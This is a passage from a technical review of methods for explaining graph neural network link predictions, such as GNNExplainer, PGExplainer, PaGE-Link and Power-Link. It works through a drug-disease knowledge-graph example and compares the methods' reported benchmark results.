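GNNExplainer also avoids sampling subgraphs during the search by running the network once on the average graph. Ying and colleagues justify this step by Jensen's inequality and a convexity assumption that they admit is false for neural networks. With all scores at 0.5, the Drug A loss is 1.25 bits on the average graph but averages 1.98 bits over the actual subgraphs, so the mask looks better than the subgraphs it represents. A less well-behaved network could even confidently predict yes for a graph with every edge at half strength and no for every subgraph of it. The gap between the two losses closes as scores approach 0 and 1, so the entropy penalty helps reduce it as well as making scores readable. However, weakening an edge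 and removing it remain different operations for a network trained on whole edges.

### Masks for typed edges

Two entities in a knowledge graph may share several facts, and a mask with one entry per pair of nodes would give (Drug A, inhibits, Protein P) and (Drug A, binds to, Protein P) the same score. Ying and colleagues address this in a footnote by giving the mask one layer per edge type. For FB15k-237, which has 14,541 entities and 237 relations, that mask would have about 50 billion entries if stored in full, so a practical program stores scores only for facts in the graph.

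If a node averages the messages from its neighbours and a mask halves one of them, the programmer must decide whether to count that neighbour as one or as half in the average. Kubo and colleagues adjust the count to follow the mask. They also add an inverse relation for each relation, as is common, so that messages can travel both ways along a fact. Each fact then has two scores, unless the two directions share a parameter.

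### PGExplainer: one network that scores the edges

GNNExplainer starts from nothing for each prediction. Luo and colleagues instead train a small neural network to produce the scores, and use the same network for every prediction. To explain the label of node *v*, PGExplainer computes a parameter for the edge between nodes *i* and *j* as

ω = MLP(**z**ᵢ, **z**ⱼ, **z**ᵥ)

where the **z**'s are the vectors that the GNN has already computed for the three nodes, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is an ordinary neural network, here with one hidden layer of 64 units. Its number of parameters doesn't depend on the size of the graph.

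During training, PGExplainer draws random graphs in which each edge survives with probability sigmoid(ω). Gradient descent can't pass through a yes-or-no draw, because a tiny change in ω usually leaves the draw unchanged and occasionally flips it. Luo and colleagues replace the draw with a smooth formula. They pick a random number ε between 0 and 1 and set the edge's weight to

*ê* = sigmoid((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω) / τ)

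All the randomness is in ε, which doesn't depend on the network, so for any given ε the weight varies smoothly with ω and the gradient can flow back to the MLP. The temperature τ controls how close the weight comes to a clean 0 or 1. For an edge with ω = 2, and so a survival probability of 0.88, two possible draws give:

| Random number ε | τ = 5 | τ = 2 | τ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
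| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

During training, PGExplainer takes each prediction in the training set, computes ω for every edge, draws several random graphs, runs the GNN on each, and averages the cross-entropy with the original prediction. It then updates the MLP using the sum of these averages over the training set. Because it averages losses over draws, PGExplainer doesn't need to run the GNN on the average graph, as GNNExplainer does.

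But the draws aren't real subgraphs either. Luo and colleagues lower the temperature τ from 5 to 2 during training because they found that relatively high temperatures work well and that very discrete graphs can hinder learning. At those temperatures, many edges have middling strength unless ω is large (see the table).

Luo and colleagues keep the size and entropy penalties and propose two more, which they leave out of their main comparison. One penalizes only the amount by which the scores' total exceeds a set limit. The other encourages edges that share a node to have similar scores, which partly compensates for drawing edges independently. In a test graph with added random edges, PGExplainer could return disconnected pieces, but it tended to return a connected subgraph when this second penalty was added.

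### Speed, reuse and fit to a single case

Once trained, PGExplainer scores a new prediction's edges in a single pass, whereas GNNExplainer must run the full network and compute a gradient at every step. Luo and colleagues report a speed-up of as much as 108 times, but that figure leaves out the time to train PGExplainer while including all of GNNExplainer's optimisation. They defend the comparison by showing that PGExplainer gives fairly good explanations after training on only a handful of examples. This defence is fair when there are thousands of predictions to explain but weak when there is only a single drug to check. Kubo and colleagues also found PGExplainer faster on all four of their knowledge graphs.

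Sharing a network also restricts the scores, because two edges with the same inputs must get the same score even if they affect the prediction differently. In its original form, PGExplainer has no input for the relation, so it can't distinguish two facts that join the same pair of entities in the same direction. Kubo and colleagues' method, RAW-Explainer, follows PGExplainer's design but adds vectors for the edge's relation, the query's subject and the query's relation. Removing the explicit relation vectors made little difference. With 50-edge explanations on WN18RR, the MRR fell from 0.489 to 0.481. Kubo and colleagues attribute this to the node vectors of NBFNet, the GNN being explained, which already reflect the relations around each node.

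On accuracy, Luo and colleagues tested both methods on graphs with planted patterns, where PGExplainer found the planted edges more reliably in every case. They credit its view of many predictions at once, and a pattern that recurs across a dataset is indeed what a shared network should be good at learning. Knowledge graphs give a more mixed picture. Kubo and colleagues gave NBFNet only the chosen edges and measured how high it ranked the true answer (MRR, higher is better):

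| Graph | GNNExplainer, 25 edges | PGExplainer, 25 edges | GNNExplainer, 1,000 edges | PGExplainer, 1,000 edges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WN18RR | 0.420 | 0.459 | 0.453 | 0.483 |
| FB15k-237 | 0.156 | 0.165 | 0.139 | 0.199 |
| NELL-995 | 0.316 | 0.277 | 0.178 | 0.284 |
| YAGO3-10 | 0.291 | 0.234 | 0.326 | 0.413 |

GNNExplainer does best on two graphs at the smallest size. Kubo and colleagues attribute this to the way it fits each case separately, which favours compact explanations. That seems plausible, but the advantage may not be general. When they repeated the test on NELL-995 with RED-GNN instead of NBFNet, PGExplainer led at 25 edges, by 0.203 to 0.166.

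### Sensitivity to starting scores and penalties

If an edge doesn't affect the prediction, the prediction loss doesn't change its score, so the penalties and its starting score determine its final score. The usual settings work badly in the Drug A example. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* lists a size weight of 0.005 and an entropy weight of 1 among the defaults of PyTorch Geometric, a popular software library, and describes starting scores as random with an average of 0.5. With five edges and those weights, the entropy penalty outweighs the size penalty once an irrelevant edge's score exceeds about 0.506. The penalties therefore push e5 towards 1 if it starts at 0.51, but towards 0 if it starts at 0.50. Raising the size weight to 0.1 moves the threshold to 0.62.

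*Explaining Classifiers Trained on Raw Hierarchical Multiple-Instance Data* (2022) has evidence that this matters in practice. It reports a grid of penalty weights for GNNExplainer on tree-structured data, averaged over three datasets and seven tasks. The numbers below are the average count of unnecessary parts in an explanation:

| Entropy weight | Size 0.005 | Size 0.01 | Size 0.05 | Size 0.1 | Size 0.5 | Size 1 |
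| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 36.8 | 23.0 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 29.7 | not reported |
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 15.3 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 12.2 |
| 0.01 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 7.2 |

The default pair of weights gives the worst result in the table. Raising the size weight doesn't reliably help. With an entropy weight of 1, the count falls to 4.1 and then jumps to 29.7, possibly because a heavy size penalty pushes all the scores so close to 0 that their order means little. These are not knowledge graphs, and good settings will differ for other data. Kubo and colleagues tuned GNNExplainer separately for each graph and settled on size weights of 1 or 4, which are hundreds of times the default, although programs may scale the penalties differently. PGExplainer appears less dependent on its penalties, at least on planted patterns. Luo and colleagues found that it did well without any penalties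 on every synthetic dataset they tried except one, where the entropy penalty was important.

The number and size of the steps also matter. Ying and colleagues report 100 to 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 with Adam, a common form of gradient descent that usually moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step. If these reported settings are accurate, 300 steps could shift *w* by about 0.3, enough to raise a score from 0.50 to 0.57. The edges could still be ranked by score, but much of the ranking could come from random differences in their starting values. For the red-and-blue task, *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* used a learning rate of 0.5 to make sure GNNExplainer converged.

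Benchmarks disagree about how unstable the results are, apparently because they use "stability" to mean different things. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives GNNExplainer an edge-stability score of 0.96 on node classification, compared with 0.86 for GraphMask, another method that learns masks, and a perfect 1.00 for all the gradient-based methods. *Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2022) found that gradient-based methods did poorly on stability, which it defines as how little an explanation changes when the node's features are slightly altered or a few of its edges are rewired. A gradient involves no random start, so it comes out the same each time on the same graph, but it can still change a lot when the graph changes a little. Rerunning GNNExplainer from several random starts is a quick way to check whether its explanation of a prediction depends on the start, but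 it doesn't test whether small changes to the graph would alter the explanation.

Training the explainer together with the predictor doesn't remove the problem. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) studies self-explaining networks and finds that they often change their edge scores when given their own explanations as input. The changes are mainly to unimportant edges, the kind whose scores GNNExplainer's loss leaves undecided.

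Some of the difficulty may lie in the network being explained. Spinelli, Scardapane and Uncini (2021), in *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, argue that equally accurate networks can differ in how easily a mask explains them. During training, they repeatedly run a short GNNExplainer search on a random node, adjust the network to do better on the resulting masked graph, and use the adjusted network to guide the main update. GNNExplainer's loss started and ended lower on networks trained this way, and the networks were no less accurate. Only people who can train the model themselves can use this method. The lower loss also doesn't show that the mask has found the edges the network relies on when the graph is whole, because a network trained to cope with masked graphs will have a lower loss on them either way.

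## How edge scores are turned into a subgraph and read

After a method scores every edge, someone must choose which edges to show. After two steps of the search on the Drug A example, the edges of the protein path (e1 and e2) scored 0.75, those of the similar-drug path (e3 and e4) scored 0.73, and the side-effect edge e5 scored 0.45. Keeping edges above 0.5 returns both paths, while keeping edges above 0.74 returns only the protein path. The two paths' scores differ by only 0.02, so a small change in the cut-off can change the explanation of the prediction.

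### Thresholds, counts and connected pieces

Ying and colleagues remove low mask values with a threshold. A fixed threshold is appropriate only if a given score means the same thing in every explanation, which is doubtful when the penalties can push all the scores up or down together. It is more common to keep the *k* highest-scoring edges, which *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* describes as the usual last step for mask-based methods. This requires only that the order of the scores be meaningful, but it assumes that every prediction depends on the same number of facts. The subgraph includes irrelevant edges if *k* is too large and breaks paths if it is too small. With *k* = 1, for example, the Drug A explanation is half of the protein path, and the model's probability on that edge alone is 0.10.

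*REVEAL-IT* (2024), which applies a GNN explainer to the training of reinforcement-learning agents, combines the two rules. It uses the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of a chosen minimum size and keeps all tied edges. In the Drug A example, a minimum of three edges would return four, because e3 and e4 have the same score.

Edges kept by a threshold or a count may not connect to each other. Suppose another run scored e1 at 0.9, e4 at 0.8, e2 at 0.7 and e3 at 0.6. The top two edges would be (Drug A, inhibits, Protein P) and (Drug C, treats, Disease B), which share no entity and complete neither path. GNNExplainer tends to favour connected subgraphs, but the final cut can still remove joining edges that have some strength in the mask. *GraphXAIN* (2024) reports a GNNExplainer result that was cut to the seven most influential nodes, some of which had no link to the node whose prediction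 was being explained. A connected subgraph needed at least 14 nodes, which was harder to read.

One remedy is to keep only the connected piece that contains the explained node, or the largest piece if the prediction concerns a whole graph. Ying and colleagues suggest the largest piece for chemistry, where the explanation should often be a single functional group. *EiG-Search* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the counterexample of p-dinitrobenzene, which has two separate NO₂ groups. A model that looks for such groups may use both, and keeping only one piece would then hide half of the evidence.

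For link prediction, whether a fragment is a mistake depends on the network. In NBFNet, a fragment that doesn't include the query's entity contributes nothing by itself. R-GCN computes a vector for each end of the link separately, so one fragment around Drug A and another around Disease B could both matter. Some knowledge-graph methods avoid the problem by extracting whole paths or, as Kubo and colleagues do, by using random walks to encourage connected explanations.

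Lu and colleagues also argue for selecting edges rather than nodes. A method that selects nodes and then keeps every edge between them can't return two sides of a triangle without the third. In a knowledge graph, selecting Drug A and Protein P would bring in every fact that links them, whether or not the model used it.

### Searching along the sorted list

EiG-Search, the method of Lu and colleagues, chooses a separate size for each prediction. It scores each edge by how far the model's output falls without it, sorts the edges, and tests the top two, the top three and so on. It keeps the subgraph with the largest gap between the model's probability on the subgraph alone and its probability on the rest of the graph. For Drug A the candidates are:

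| Edges kept | Probability, kept alone | Probability, removed | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e1, e2 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| e1, e2, e3 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| e1, e2, e3, e4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The search returns both paths and leaves out e5, which seems correct here. However, it doesn't penalize size, so it adds e4 for a gain of only 0.05.

The number of candidates grows linearly with the number of edges instead of doubling with each one. Lu and colleagues report 0.14 seconds per explanation on a set of molecules, against 1.44 for GNNExplainer and about 420 for SubgraphX, an earlier method that searches over subgraphs. However, EiG-Search only tests subgraphs made of the top edges in its list, so it never tests e3 and e4 as a pair. If either path alone gave the full 0.90, deleting any one edge would score zero and the order of the list would be arbitrary.

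Adding the size search to other methods, including GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, also improved their results on the three datasets Lu and colleagues tried. Some of this improvement is expected, because they grade explanations by the same gap that the search maximises. Their argument against a fixed size doesn't depend on those results. Nitrobenzene has one NO₂ group and p-dinitrobenzene has two, so no single size suits both.

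### Four kinds of score

The scores themselves can come from several sources, and they answer different questions:

| Score | Question it answers | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned mask | How strong should this edge be in a weakened graph that preserves the prediction? | 0 to 1 |
| Gradient | How fast does the output change as this edge's strength changes slightly? | any number, positive or negative |
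| Deletion | How far does the output fall if this edge alone goes? | units of the output, positive or negative |
| Attention | How much weight does this message get among those reaching the same node? | usually 0 to 1, totalling 1 at each node |

The first three can be worked out for Drug A, using the formula from the mask search:

| Edges | Deletion | Gradient, all edges at full strength | Gradient, all edges at half strength | Mask after two steps |
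| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e1, e2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| e3, e4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| e5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

The deletion score of e1 is twice that of e3, but their mask scores are nearly equal, and e5, which has no effect, gets more than half the mask score of e1. Deletion scores also depend on the units of the output. In log-odds instead of probabilities, deleting e1 lowers the output by 0.81 and deleting e3 lowers it by 0.46, so the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.8.

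Deletion and gradient agree at full strength only because the invented formula is a straight line in each edge's strength. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* proves that they also agree in a linear network if each layer's copy of an edge has its own score. With one score per fact they can differ even there. If a message crosses a fact in one layer and returns along it in the next, its contribution can grow with the square of the fact's strength, which makes the gradient at full strength twice the deletion effect. In nonlinear networks, gradients can also shrink towards zero where the output has levelled off, although removing the edge entirely would still change it. Lu and colleagues use deletion scores partly for this reason. (They call them "linear gradients", but *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* shows that for a single edge in an unweighted graph, the two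 are the same.)

Deleting an edge can mean removing it from the graph's structure or only masking its message, and *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) examines the difference. Suppose a node averages two incoming messages, 4 and 2, to get 3. Removing the second edge from the structure leaves an average of 4. Masking its message while still counting the edge gives (4 + 0)/2, or 2. The same edge could therefore get scores of opposite sign, depending on which operation is used.

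Some GNNs already compute attention weights to decide how much each incoming message counts, so using them as edge scores takes no extra computation. But a weight of 1 may only mean that a node has a single neighbour. Ying and colleagues object that the weights are the same whichever node's prediction is being explained, and that an edge has a different weight in each layer, with no obvious rule for which to use. The first objection is weaker for networks that run message passing anew for each query, because they can compute new weights each time. A common answer to the second is to average the weights over layers. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) treats that average as a baseline and checks it against the change in output when the network's attention to one edge is reduced. Some check of this kind is necessary because a node can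 give a message a high weight but have little influence on the prediction itself.

### How the scores compare in tests

In an early comparison on a knowledge graph, *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs*, Daza, Chu and colleagues (2024) asked which edges account for the similarity of two nodes' vectors, rather than for a predicted missing link. They cut GNNExplainer's mask at 0.5 and gradient scores at 0, then recorded whether the similarity rose or fell when they kept only the edges above the cut or only those below it. Their overlap measure is 0 if the two groups always have opposite effects and 1 if their effects can't be told apart. On DBpedia50k, a graph of about 30,000 entities drawn from Wikipedia data, GNNExplainer's overlap was between 0.54 and 0.62, depending on how they trained the network. The two gradient methods scored between 0.03 and 0.07.

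The gap is large, but the test suits signed scores. GNNExplainer looks for edges that *preserve* an output, and a subgraph that preserved the similarity almost exactly would be about as likely to raise it slightly as to lower it. Also, as Daza and colleagues describe the test, they multiply each kept edge by its score, so an edge with a negative gradient enters the network with a negative weight instead of simply being kept. Gradients did not always work either. On a graph of film actors, with one of the four training methods, their overlap was about 0.5. On the other graphs the researchers tried with one training method, dropping up to 90% of the selected edges hardly changed the effects of Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as the edges go from zero to full strength.

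*Measuring What Matters* is broader and newer, with about two million explanations from eight methods, though its graphs are not standard knowledge graphs. It removes edges in order of score and counts how often the output falls faster than with a random order, so that 0.5 is roughly chance. Its results for classifying links include:

| Method | Share of steps better than random | Seconds per explanation |
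| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 1.75 |
| GraphMask | 0.31 | 12.43 |

A value under 0.5 does not necessarily mean worse than random, because ties count as failures. Input×Gradient and saliency get different results even though every edge in an unweighted graph has a strength of 1, so multiplying the gradient by the input does not change it. The most likely reason is that common implementations of saliency drop the gradient's sign, and so rank strong evidence against a prediction beside strong evidence for it.

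*Measuring What Matters* attributes GNNExplainer's weak results to random perturbations and a lack of access to the model's internals, but that can't be right as stated, because GNNExplainer sends gradients through the model at every step. A better explanation may be that this test gives high scores to edges whose removal harms the prediction, whereas GNNExplainer optimises for edges that are enough to preserve the prediction when kept. GNNExplainer ranks well in the same benchmark for scoring node features in classification tasks. For edges, a signed gradient takes little compute and seems a sensible first thing to try, although the benchmark didn't test PGExplainer.

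### Why single-edge scores do not add up

The single-deletion scores of e1 and e3 greatly understate the effect of deleting both edges. The edges lie on redundant paths, so deleting one has little effect while the other path is intact.

The edges within a path have the opposite relation. Neither e1 nor e2 achieves anything alone, but together they raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.85. This is synergy. It looks quite different when one starts from the full graph and deletes:

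| Pair | Relation | Costs of single deletions, added | Cost of deleting both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e1, e2 | both needed for one path | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| e1, e3 | from alternative paths | 0.15 | 0.80 |

If deleting a group of edges lowers the prediction score by more than the sum of the drops from deleting each edge alone, the edges were redundant with one another. If it lowers the score by less, the edges probably depended on one another, so deleting one already made the others useless. The pattern reverses when edges are added to an empty graph.

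One way to make the scores add up is to use Shapley values, which average an edge's effect over all the orders in which the edges could be added. For Drug A this gives 0.21 each to e1 and e2 and 0.19 each to e3 and e4, which total 0.80. Integrated Gradients gives the same numbers here. But four similar scores would also fit a model that just counted relevant facts. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that Shapley values give no insight into joint contributions, and it computes scores for groups of edges as well. The most detailed version, Möbius interactions, gives every group a score. Here the protein path gets 0.75, the similar-drug path gets 0.70, and all four edges together get −0.65, which corrects for the overlap between the paths. All other groups get zero. These scores describe the model completely, but a graph of 1,000 edges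 has 499,500 pairs alone, so a general method has to limit which groups it considers.

### SeeExplainer: scoring edges in blocks

*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) limits the groups by dividing the graph into blocks. Its method, SeeExplainer, takes the √*n* nodes with the most edges as centres, where *n* is the number of nodes in the graph, and assigns every other node to a centre by breadth-first search. It splits a block in two if the halves' ratios of edges to nodes add up to more than the ratio of the whole block. Then it deletes each block, and each edge between blocks, and measures how much the output falls. The explanation consists of the blocks and edges whose deletion lowers the output more than deleting a single edge does on average.

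On Drug A the average single-edge cost is 0.06. With two centres, Drug A and Disease B, the blocks depend on how the program breaks ties, because Protein P and Drug C are equally close to both. (The figures below take deleting a block to mean deleting the edges inside it.)

- If both go with Drug A, the block contains e1, e3 and e5, and deleting it costs 0.80. SeeExplainer keeps the block and e2. It has detected the redundancy.
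- If Drug C goes with Disease B instead, the method keeps only e1, e2 and e5. The similar-drug path disappears from the explanation.

The irrelevant edge e5 stays in the subgraph either way because it shares a block with e1. The graph's structure alone determines the blocks, and the model is used only after they are fixed.

Chen and colleagues motivate the method with a nitro group that contributes more than the sum of its bonds' contributions, which they call synergy. But if contribution is measured by deletion, such an excess indicates redundancy. Their threshold doesn't establish synergy either, since deleting a block of ten ordinary edges can easily have a larger effect than deleting one average edge.

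The reported results are nevertheless strong. On ten graph-classification datasets and two types of GNN, SeeExplainer had the best score in all 20 comparisons. The score is the gap that EiG-Search maximises, multiplied by 100. On Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules, SeeExplainer scored 78.6 with one GNN and 87.7 with the other, while the runner-up, EiG-Search, scored 55.6 and 57.7. The narrowest win was 55.3 to 54.4. Removing either the blocks or the edges between them from the explanations lowered the score in every case. In 11 of the 20 cases, the full explanation scored higher than the sum of the two parts' scores, which is better evidence of synergy than the threshold is.

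It's hard to know how much of SeeExplainer's lead comes from scoring edges jointly. Chen and colleagues made the rival methods drop between 50% and 90% of the graph and averaged the results, while SeeExplainer returned the same subgraph at every setting. If its subgraphs were often larger, their size alone could have helped. They also describe EiG-Search as dependent on a preset *k*, which suggests that they ran it without its main feature, the size search. None of the datasets is a knowledge graph. In a knowledge graph, a few hub entities with thousands of facts would probably become the centres of very large blocks.

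### What a score supports

A high mask score means the search found the edge useful for preserving the prediction alongside the other edges it kept. It doesn't mean the prediction would fail without the edge. A high deletion score shows that removing the edge changes the output, at least under the chosen definition of deletion. Large gradients are weaker evidence because they describe only the effect of a small change.

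Low scores are harder to interpret. A low mask score can mark an irrelevant fact, contrary evidence, or a backup path that the search dropped. A deletion score near zero means that removing that edge alone has little effect, but the edge may still be one of several that can replace each other. The quickest check is to delete the chosen explanation and see whether the prediction changes. If it doesn't, the low-scoring edges contain another sufficient reason for the prediction.

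A middling mask score, such as the 0.45 for e5, often means that the search stopped early or that the prediction loss never moved the edge's score, so it shouldn't be read as moderate importance. *i-WiViG* (2025), which studies graphs built from images, includes a case where nearly all scores were middling. On one dataset, scores from GSAT, a network that learns to score its own edges, averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The paper measures how much better a model does when edges are added in order of score than when they are removed in that order. The difference was 0.04 for GSAT and 0.51 for the i-WiViG method, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.35.

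Many explanations are usually more useful for debugging than one. Ying and colleagues propose aligning the explanations of all predictions in a class and taking a median, which gives a typical pattern to compare individual cases with. If facts about side effects scored highly across many "treats" predictions, a developer could delete those facts, rerun the model, and see whether its answers changed. *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* instead uses scores to prune edges from the graph the network runs on.

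A pharmacologist choosing what to test in a laboratory can use the scores to decide which facts to check first. For Drug A, that would be whether the drug inhibits Protein P. If that record, e1, were wrong and had to be deleted, the model's output would still be 0.80, but it would depend entirely on Drug A's resemblance to Drug C. The pharmacologist would then have to decide whether that resemblance is worth an experiment.

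## Explaining graph neural networks that predict missing links

Someone who asks why a model links Drug A to Disease B usually expects a chain of facts from the drug to the disease. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer aren't designed to find one. *PaGE-Link* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the top edges these methods select for a predicted link often don't connect to one or both of its ends.

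Link prediction also enlarges the search. The computation graph has to cover the surroundings of both entities, so Zhang and colleagues estimate that it has about twice as many edges as the graph for a single node. If one node's graph has *m* edges, the number of possible subgraphs is about 2^*m* times larger for link prediction.

An edge's score should also depend on the relation in the query. The triples (Drug A, treats, Disease B) and (Drug A, causes, Disease B) join the same two entities, but a fact that supports one may count against the other. Direction matters because a chain may have to follow some edges backwards. If the graph stored e2 as (Disease B, involves, Protein P), the protein path would run forwards along e1 and then backwards along e2.

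For some networks, paths are part of the computation as well as a convenient format. *AlertStar* (2026) gives the definition behind NBFNet, which represents a pair of entities *u* and *v* under a query relation *q* as

**h**_q(*u*, *v*) = ⊕ over all paths *P* from *u* to *v* of ( ⊗ over the edges *e* in *P* of **w**_q(*e*) )

The operator ⊗ combines the edges of one path, and ⊕ combines the paths. If ⊗ is multiplication and ⊕ is addition, the result is the Katz index, an old measure of how well paths connect two nodes. If ⊗ is addition and ⊕ is the minimum, the result is the shortest distance between them. NBFNet learns its own versions of both operators. It uses message passing because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. The side-effect edge e5 can enter this sum only through routes that go out to the side effect and come back.

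R-GCN computes the two entities' vectors separately, so e5 can change the drug's vector without being on any path to the disease. A method that returns only paths can't include that kind of evidence.

### PaGE-Link: prune, learn a mask, extract short paths

Zhang and colleagues want explanations made of short paths that avoid entities with many links. In their example, a shopper who bought vanilla cookies gets a recommendation for vanilla ice cream. A path through "grocery" would be uninformative because that entity connects to so many products, so they prefer the more specific path through "vanilla."

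PaGE-Link starts by pruning the computation graph to its *k*-core. It deletes every entity with fewer than *k* links, then every entity that has fallen below *k* as a result, and so on, but always keeps the two ends of the prediction. With *k* = 2, the side effect in the Drug A graph disappears along with e5. No path from drug to disease needs a dead end like this, so the pruning doesn't affect the path search. But it rules out e5 as an explanation before the method has tested it on the model, and the R-GCN that Zhang and colleagues explain in their experiments could use such a fact. A larger *k* can do more damage. With *k* = 3, Protein P and Drug C would both be deleted, and no path would remain. Zhang and colleagues think this very unlikely in practice, because predicted links usually have too many connecting paths.

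The method then learns an edge mask with GNNExplainer's prediction loss plus a term for paths. At each training step, an edge leading into entity *v* gets the score

log *m* − log *D*ᵥ

where *m* is the edge's mask value and *D*ᵥ is the number of links *v* has. A path's score is the sum over its edges. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, finds the five best paths, and the path term pushes their mask values up and all others down. After training, one more search picks the paths to show.

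The penalty for well-connected entities can easily outweigh the mask. After the two training steps shown earlier, the Drug A mask gave 0.75 to the protein path's edges and 0.73 to those of the similar-drug path. If every entity after the first has two links, the protein path scores slightly higher, at −1.96 compared with −2.02. If Drug C is instead a common drug with 50 links, the score of its path falls to −5.23, and the protein path would score higher even if its edges had mask values of only 0.15. The penalty may be a good editorial choice, but it can hide a path that the model relies on.

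No available graph came with known correct explanations, so Zhang and colleagues built two. For AugCitation, they took a citation network and added a "likes" link between an author and a paper whenever a short path through entities with few links joined them. Those paths then served as the correct explanation of the new link. UserItemAttr is a synthetic shopping graph made by the same rule. They trained an R-GCN to predict the "likes" links and measured how well each method's mask separated the correct edges from the rest. The measure is AUC, the chance that a random correct edge outscores a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing:

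| Graph | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | PaGE-Link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AugCitation | 0.829 | 0.586 | 0.928 |
| UserItemAttr | 0.608 | 0.578 | 0.954 |

These results are biased towards PaGE-Link because the rule that generated the correct paths favours short, specific paths, as the method itself does. The R-GCN may also have learned to predict the links in some other way.

Zhang and colleagues also showed people the three methods' explanations for 100 predicted links, and participants chose PaGE-Link's as the best in 79% of 340 responses. One of its explanations was that Vipin Kumar had written a paper with Shashi Shekhar, who wrote the recommended paper. The other methods' explanations for that link were harder to interpret. These results are evidence of plausibility, but a later survey suggests that much of the preference was for the path format.

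### Power-Link: matrix powers in place of path search

Chang, Ye and colleagues (2024) argue in *Path-based Explanation for Knowledge Graph Completion* that PaGE-Link's repeated path search can't run in parallel on a graphics processor, and that it selects paths too early in training, when the mask is still close to arbitrary. The search therefore picks arbitrary paths, and the path term then reinforces them. In one of their examples, PaGE-Link returned the same paths as GNNExplainer.

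Power-Link scores edges with a small neural network. The network takes as input the vectors for the subject, relation and object of both the edge and the triple being explained. Two edges that join the same entities can therefore get different scores. Power-Link trains this network from scratch for each prediction.

To favour paths, Power-Link puts the edge scores in a matrix *M*, with one row and one column per entity. Multiplying *M* by itself gives, for each pair of entities, the sum over all two-step routes of the product of their edge scores. For Drug A and Disease B, with the mask values above, this is

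0.75² + 0.73² ≈ 1.10

Power-Link divides the result by the number of routes, here two, and takes the root that matches their length. This gives 0.74, a typical score for an edge on those routes. It repeats this for each length up to a limit (three steps in the experiments), averages the results, and rewards a high average. It needs to compute only the row for the query's subject, so each extra step takes one vector-matrix multiplication. Training raises the scores of all routes together, so a poor choice early on does less harm. Dijkstra's algorithm runs only once, at the end, to extract the best paths.

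Rewarding every path does not show which ones the model uses. Chang and colleagues tested this by removing each part of the loss in turn. They measured how often a prediction fell in the ranking after they deleted the top explanatory path. For one network on FB15k-237, the full method scored 0.629, compared with 0.599 without the path term and 0.168 without the prediction loss. The prediction loss, which is the older mutual-information objective, therefore contributed far more to this score than the path term, which added a little.

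Chang and colleagues tested nine combinations of GNN and scoring function, and adapted GNNExplainer and PGExplainer to return paths as well. Four of the nine on FB15k-237 give a fair idea of the spread:

| Model | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | PaGE-Link | Power-Link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WGCN with DistMult | 0.558 | 0.588 | 0.588 | 0.629 |
| WGCN with ConvE | 0.376 | 0.450 | 0.374 | 0.474 |
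| R-GCN with DistMult | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.234 |
| CompGCN with TransE | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

The claim that Power-Link is consistently better than other explainers is too strong. For one model on WN18RR, GNNExplainer scored 0.675 and Power-Link scored 0.550. The choice of model also matters far more than the choice of explainer. With CompGCN and TransE, deleting the top path lowered the rank of only 1.4% of predictions, whichever explainer chose the path.

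Chang and colleagues suspect that some networks are easier to explain than others. Alternatively, CompGCN may hardly use these paths. Chang and colleagues mention earlier work which found that GNN layers add little to link prediction, and a model can predict links without the edges if its entity vectors already contain the necessary information. If CompGCN works this way, a method that always returns a path will produce a neat chain of facts on which the prediction doesn't depend.

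In a survey with 300 responses, where people could pick more than one explanation as the best, 64.7% picked Power-Link's, 58.7% PGExplainer's, 56.7% GNNExplainer's and 55.0% PaGE-Link's. PaGE-Link had a large lead in its own survey, but not in this one, where its rivals also returned paths. Power-Link's gain on PaGE-Link's two test graphs is also small. The AUC improvement is given as 0.05 in the text but as 0.005 on each graph in the accompanying table.

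### Weighting relations by hand or by learning

Some users know in advance which relations would make a useful explanation. In *Controllable Edge-Type-Specific Interpretation in Multi-Relational Graph Neural Networks for Drug Response Prediction*, Li, Gui and colleagues (2024) let these users set a weight for each relation. Their method, CETExplainer, adds the weights to the mutual-information objective. They applied it to a graph of cancer cell lines and drugs with four relations: sensitivity, resistance, similarity between drugs and similarity between cell lines. They gave a weight of 0.4 to the two relations that an unweighted run had neglected, and 0.1 to the others. Sensitivity edges made up 11% of the top ten edges, compared with 2% under GNNExplainer.

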